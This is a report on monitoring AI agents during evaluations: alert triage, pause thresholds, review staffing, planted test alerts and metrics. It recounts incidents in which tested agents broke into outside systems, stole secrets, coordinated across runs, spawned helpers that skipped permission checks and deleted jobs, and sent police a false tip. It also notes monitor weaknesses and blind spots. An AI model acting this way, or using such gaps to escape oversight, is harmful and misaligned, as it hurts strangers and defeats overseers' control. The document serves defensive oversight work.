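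By 03:15 the agent has made 40 more attempts. Software should combine the alerts into one case, so that the person on call gets one page instead of 41. To make this possible, every event needs a label that identifies its run. But grouping by run can hide a joint attack. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together from separate runs, and a reviewer who looked at a single run would have seen only part of the attack. The software should therefore also group alerts by target and by shared server, and it should reopen a case when a new kind of alert arrives.

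A second stage, usually a language model with more context, then removes obvious false alarms. It needs the scope and the result of the login attempt. It can discard a real attack, and it may have weaknesses that an agent could exploit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system early in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since patched.

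The severity level determines whom the system contacts and how fast. OpenAI is developing triggers for this, including attempts to get around a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of other companies' security controls. An alert can be uncertain and still deserve a high severity rating. A 2% chance of a break-in that costs a stranger $100,000 is an expected loss of $2,000, so it should come before a 90% chance of $500 of damage to the test environment, which is an expected loss of $450.

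After tracing the login to a test, the person on call still has to judge whether the scope allowed it. She may have only half an hour, so she needs the scope, the owner of the address and the agent's recent actions in one place.

She needs the authority to stop the run and a tool that finds the right machines. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, which might have shortened the delay of more than five hours on 19 July. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because the cause of the alert remains until somebody fixes it. When Anthropic resumed most of its training after a pause in the summer, it kept some high-risk environments off until staff could review them by hand.

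Finally, her verdict and reasons should go back to the people who maintain the monitor. If she wrongly dismisses the login and they suppress similar alerts, the next agent to attack that server won't trigger an alert. But if nobody acts on the verdicts, the same false alarms will keep coming, and staff may get used to them.

METR (2026) reports that an outside attacker stole one of its keys to a developer's public models in March and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. The first reason METR gives for not noticing is that its large evaluations had accustomed staff to odd error messages, many of them spurious. This is the closest thing to a documented case of alert fatigue at an organisation that tests agents, but METR doesn't use the term, and the attacker was an outsider, not an agent under test. Two other weaknesses contributed. Not all staff could see on the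 usage dashboard which requests the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key. METR has since expanded its monitoring and worked to eliminate "noise" alerts.

### When to pause

Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, C the cost of a needless pause, and H the harm that a pause would prevent if the alert is correct. A team that pauses loses C whenever the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it lets the run continue, its expected cost is pH. Pausing is better when

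$$pH > (1-p)\,C$$

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the team should pause when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

This is the earlier rule for escalating an alert, written as a probability instead of a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a needless pause costs $100 in staff time and idle machines, and a pause during a break-in would prevent $100,000 of damage. The threshold for pausing is then 100/100,100, or about 0.1%. An alert from the imagined monitor on Anthropic's runs has about a 0.4% chance of being correct, so the team should pause at every alert. It would pause 1,410 harmless runs, at a cost of $141,000, and prevent 5.4 break-ins that would have done $540,000 of damage.

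The threshold rises to about 1% if each false alarm ends the run and wastes $1,000 of work. The needless stops cost $1.41 million, far more than the damage that stopping prevents. Developers can therefore get more out of an inaccurate monitor by making its interruptions less expensive. For instance, they could save the state of the agent and its machines, then resume from there if the alert turns out to be false. This won't always work, because a practice target may shut down on a timer while the agent is waiting.

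Delay matters because H includes only the harm that a pause can still prevent. If the agent has already done 80% of the damage when the alert arrives, H falls to $20,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5%, so the same alert no longer justifies even a $100 pause. But an agent that has finished one break-in may be about to start another, and H should also include the harm a pause would prevent there.

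The developer pays C, while strangers suffer most of H. A developer that counted only a tenth of the strangers' losses would set the threshold at about 1% and let the run continue. These dollar figures are guesses, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Still, a team can debate and agree on rough values more calmly before a run than in the middle of the night with an agent still running.

Even a correct rule can be unpopular. If the team in the example pauses ten runs a week, it will stop a real break-in about once every 26 weeks. There is a 68% chance that all 100 pauses in the first ten weeks will be needless. By then, the researchers whose experiments it interrupted would probably have seen only disruption, and someone would suggest raising the threshold.

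If the team agreed to weaken the rule, it would save time immediately, but a missed break-in might not come to light for months, as with Anthropic's oldest incident. The change would therefore look like a success. Somebody outside the evaluation team should have to approve any weakening of the rule, after seeing estimates of the hours it would save and the break-ins it would miss.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

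The reforms differ mainly in whether a run continues while people investigate.

| | After an alert | Delay before the run stops | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff get a notification, or a page at any hour if the alert is severe. Those paged should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false | Up to about an hour, if staff and software meet both 30-minute targets | Up to half an hour of the responders' time, or a pause |
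| Anthropic | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | None | The rest of the run |
| AISI | A monitor built for the evaluation will flag or block the action | None if it blocks | Small if it only flags, larger if it blocks |

OpenAI's responders now need a reason to let a run continue. In June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The monitors that read agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people around the clock, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

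These rules would have made a large difference on 19 July if responders could have worked out which runs to pause, though that may have been the main difficulty that day. The alert came at 12:03. Even with half an hour to notify staff and another to investigate, responders would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and took over the underlying machine at 15:59.

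A response within an hour would have been too slow on 11 July. Agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and three minutes later one of Hugging Face's machines sent back its secrets. By 05:04 the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. Once the upload had begun, only an automatic block could have prevented the theft. To prevent it, OpenAI's procedure would have had to start with an earlier warning, which OpenAI believes its current monitors would have provided.

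The new rule's effect also depends on how OpenAI defines a false positive. The responders on 27 June could have called the port sweep a false positive because they had traced it to an authorised test. The rule would have changed their decision only if they also had to show that the test allowed the sweep.

Anthropic's classifier acts before anyone investigates, which is the safest choice for a sealed test. When a run leaves the scope, Anthropic wants its testing partners' monitors to end it and alert a person.

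AISI can't apply the same rule to tests that need the internet. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. A more capable agent can do more damage, which raises H and lowers the threshold in the stopping rule, so a team should recalculate the threshold and reconsider the risk for every new model.

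Anthropic went further in October, after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic won't restore live internet access to its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

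That condition is sensible, but "reliably" should be quantified. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of such actions, Anthropic would have to test it on 59 independent cases and see it catch them all.

### What a search of 481 million transcripts can show

Live monitors can't check runs that finished before anyone turned the monitors on. To check those runs, a developer has to search old transcripts, and reading every one carefully would take too many resources. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts therefore began with a lightweight scan, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

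The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. An incident had to get through both stages to be found, so the overall detection rate is the product of the two stages' rates. If the scan caught 95% of incidents and Claude recognised 90% of those, the search would find about 86%. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 40% (95% confidence interval). The result is also less impressive because Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it started the search.

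Even so, the collection probably contains fewer than six other incidents of this kind. If six more existed and the search had only a 40% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all six would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

That calculation assumes that the search missed incidents independently, so a shared blind spot would invalidate it. The scan looked for signs such as public internet addresses, so it could have missed an agent that attacked only Anthropic's internal systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's systems. If Claude read the agents' reasoning in the second stage, a claim that the internet was simulated could have misled Claude, as such a claim misled the offline monitor.

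The search was also limited to what Anthropic had recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster while Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, and they could not have found the deletion by searching transcripts.

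Finding nothing else "as severe" also doesn't rule out milder incidents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the false police tip to 18 July, well before Anthropic published the search results in September. The tip doesn't contradict those results, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than the break-ins. But the search doesn't show how often Claude does something improper on a real website.

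Anthropic could not settle the question by sampling the 472 million transcripts the scan discarded. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for more than 470,000 incidents. Anthropic could learn more by writing new versions of the incidents, with different excuses and less obvious signs of internet access, adding them to the collection and counting how many the search found.

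A stricter first stage leaves less to read, as another of Anthropic's searches shows. For nearly a year, until April 2026, contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search about 133 million past exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in the 62.

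At 20 minutes each, one person could read those 62 transcripts in about 21 hours. But a search that flags so few may also miss more. Anthropic can use the red-teaming to check, because it produced harmful requests that the company knows about. If the company can count the red-teaming transcripts that contained such requests, it can calculate what share the search flagged.

### A team with 60 review hours a week

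Most developers will have more flags than they have time to read. Suppose a team runs 10,000 hacking tests a week and ten of them are harmful, a base rate between those in Anthropic's and AISI's tests. Two reviewers have 30 hours each, and a flag takes 20 minutes to judge, so they can read 180 flags. They recognise every real attack they review, but they also pause one in ten of the harmless runs they review because they can't rule out harm.

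The monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 5% of harmless ones, which produces about 509 flags, nine of them correct. Reading all of them would take 170 hours. If the reviewers read the flags in the order they arrive and stop after 60 hours, they will get through about a third and find three of the ten attacks.

The team could raise the threshold until reviewers have time to check every flag. Suppose the monitor then flags 60% of harmful runs and 1.5% of harmless ones. The reviewers would get 156 flags, check them all in 52 hours and find six attacks.

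Software could also stop runs automatically when an agent crosses a clear boundary, such as by connecting to an address outside the scope. Suppose this catches seven of the ten attacks and also stops 20 harmless runs (0.2%). Checking these 27 stops takes nine hours. The reviewers can spend the other 51 hours on a random sample of the original monitor's remaining flags, or on the flags with the highest scores. The table assumes that the monitor is as good at spotting the remaining three attacks as the other seven.

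| Policy | Attacks missed | Needless pauses and stops | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag, with enough staff | 1 | 50 | 170 |
| Read flags until the hours run out | 6.8 | 18 | 60 |
| Stricter threshold | 4 | 15 | 52 |
| Automatic stops, random sample of the rest | 2.2 | 35 | 60 |
| Automatic stops, highest scores of the rest | 1.2 | 35 | 59 |

The worst policy is to promise to read every flag without the staff to do it. The monitor is nominally the most sensitive, but most of its flags go unread, and each unread flag on a real attack is a missed detection.

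Combining automatic stops with a review of the highest scores misses 2.8 fewer attacks than the stricter threshold but causes 20 more needless interruptions, or about seven for each extra attack caught. By the stopping rule, that is worthwhile if an attack does more than seven times as much harm as a needless stop. The stops also take effect at the moment of the violation, whereas a reviewer might not open a flag until hours later. Some of the attacks listed in the table as caught under the other policies would therefore already have done their damage.

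These results depend on how many attacks cross a clear boundary. If agents did most of their harm through permitted sites, as they did at AISI, the automatic stops might catch only three of the ten attacks. Reviewing a random sample would then miss about five attacks, more than the stricter threshold would. Reviewing the highest scores would miss about three.

Reviewers should still spend a few hours a week reading randomly sampled runs, including some that raised no flag. If they read only runs with high scores, they won't find the ones the monitor scores too low, and a new model may attack in a way that the monitor has not learned to recognise.

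### Ownership, authority and test alerts

Every severe alert needs one named person who is responsible for it until it is closed. OpenAI found that misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now specifying which teams must respond and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI may page its safety, security and research teams about the same alert. This brings in more expertise, but unless one person is in charge, each team could assume that another is handling it.

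The person on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone. If she has to wake a manager first, stopping the run depends on the manager answering the phone. She also needs to know that nobody will blame her for an unnecessary pause if she followed the rule. Otherwise she will apply a higher threshold than the one the team agreed on.

Rotation spreads the strain of night pages and gives people a break before their attention fades. Having a reviewer awake at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time people before holidays and illness. A small team will usually have to rely on paging at night, so it will need automatic stops for anything that can't wait for someone to wake up. Information can also get lost at each handover, much as news of the message board never reached OpenAI's leaders. The next person on call should get a written list of open cases and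 of unusual behaviour that the team has decided to tolerate.

Planting test alerts is the most direct way to find out whether this process works. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, but a developer should test its reviewers too. Someone outside the review team could insert five realistic attack transcripts into the queue each week and record whether each one leads to a decision to stop. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take less than 3% of the 60 hours.

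A small number of planted alerts can reveal only large problems. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 in the first month, the true catch rate could be from 68% to 99%. If they catch 234 of 260 over a year, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%. With the stricter threshold, planted alerts would also raise the share of attacks in the queue, real or planted, from 4% to about 7%, which might help reviewers stay alert to them.

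Some of the test alerts should arrive at night or at a weekend, and some should require the person on call to stop a dummy run, so that the team learns whether the stop button works. The transcripts should include more than copies of the 2026 incidents. The main risk of test alerts is that a reviewer will mistake a real attack for a drill. The software should reveal which alerts were planted only after the reviewer has made a decision, and nobody should be allowed to close an alert because it looks like a test.

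### What to measure

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of runs with a live monitor | Attacks that nobody could have stopped |
| Share of planted attacks that lead to a stop | Losses anywhere between the monitor and the decision |
| Time from the harmful action to the stop, including the slowest cases | Damage that agents can do before anyone intervenes |
| Flags left unread each week | Too few reviewers, or too low a threshold |
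| Needless stops, and the work lost to them | Growing pressure to weaken the rule |
| Share of incidents that the developer's own monitors found first | Dependence on luck and outsiders |

A team should measure its response time from the agent's action, not from the alert. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case this year, in which contractors obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then they had had access for about two weeks.

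The last measure in the table would have embarrassed Anthropic in July. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Developers should also record how long it takes to tell the people affected, who can't protect themselves until they know. Philadelphia police had marked Claude's invented tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it did little harm. Bot Mutiny reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the agent had stolen passwords instead, its victims would have gone two months without knowing to change them.
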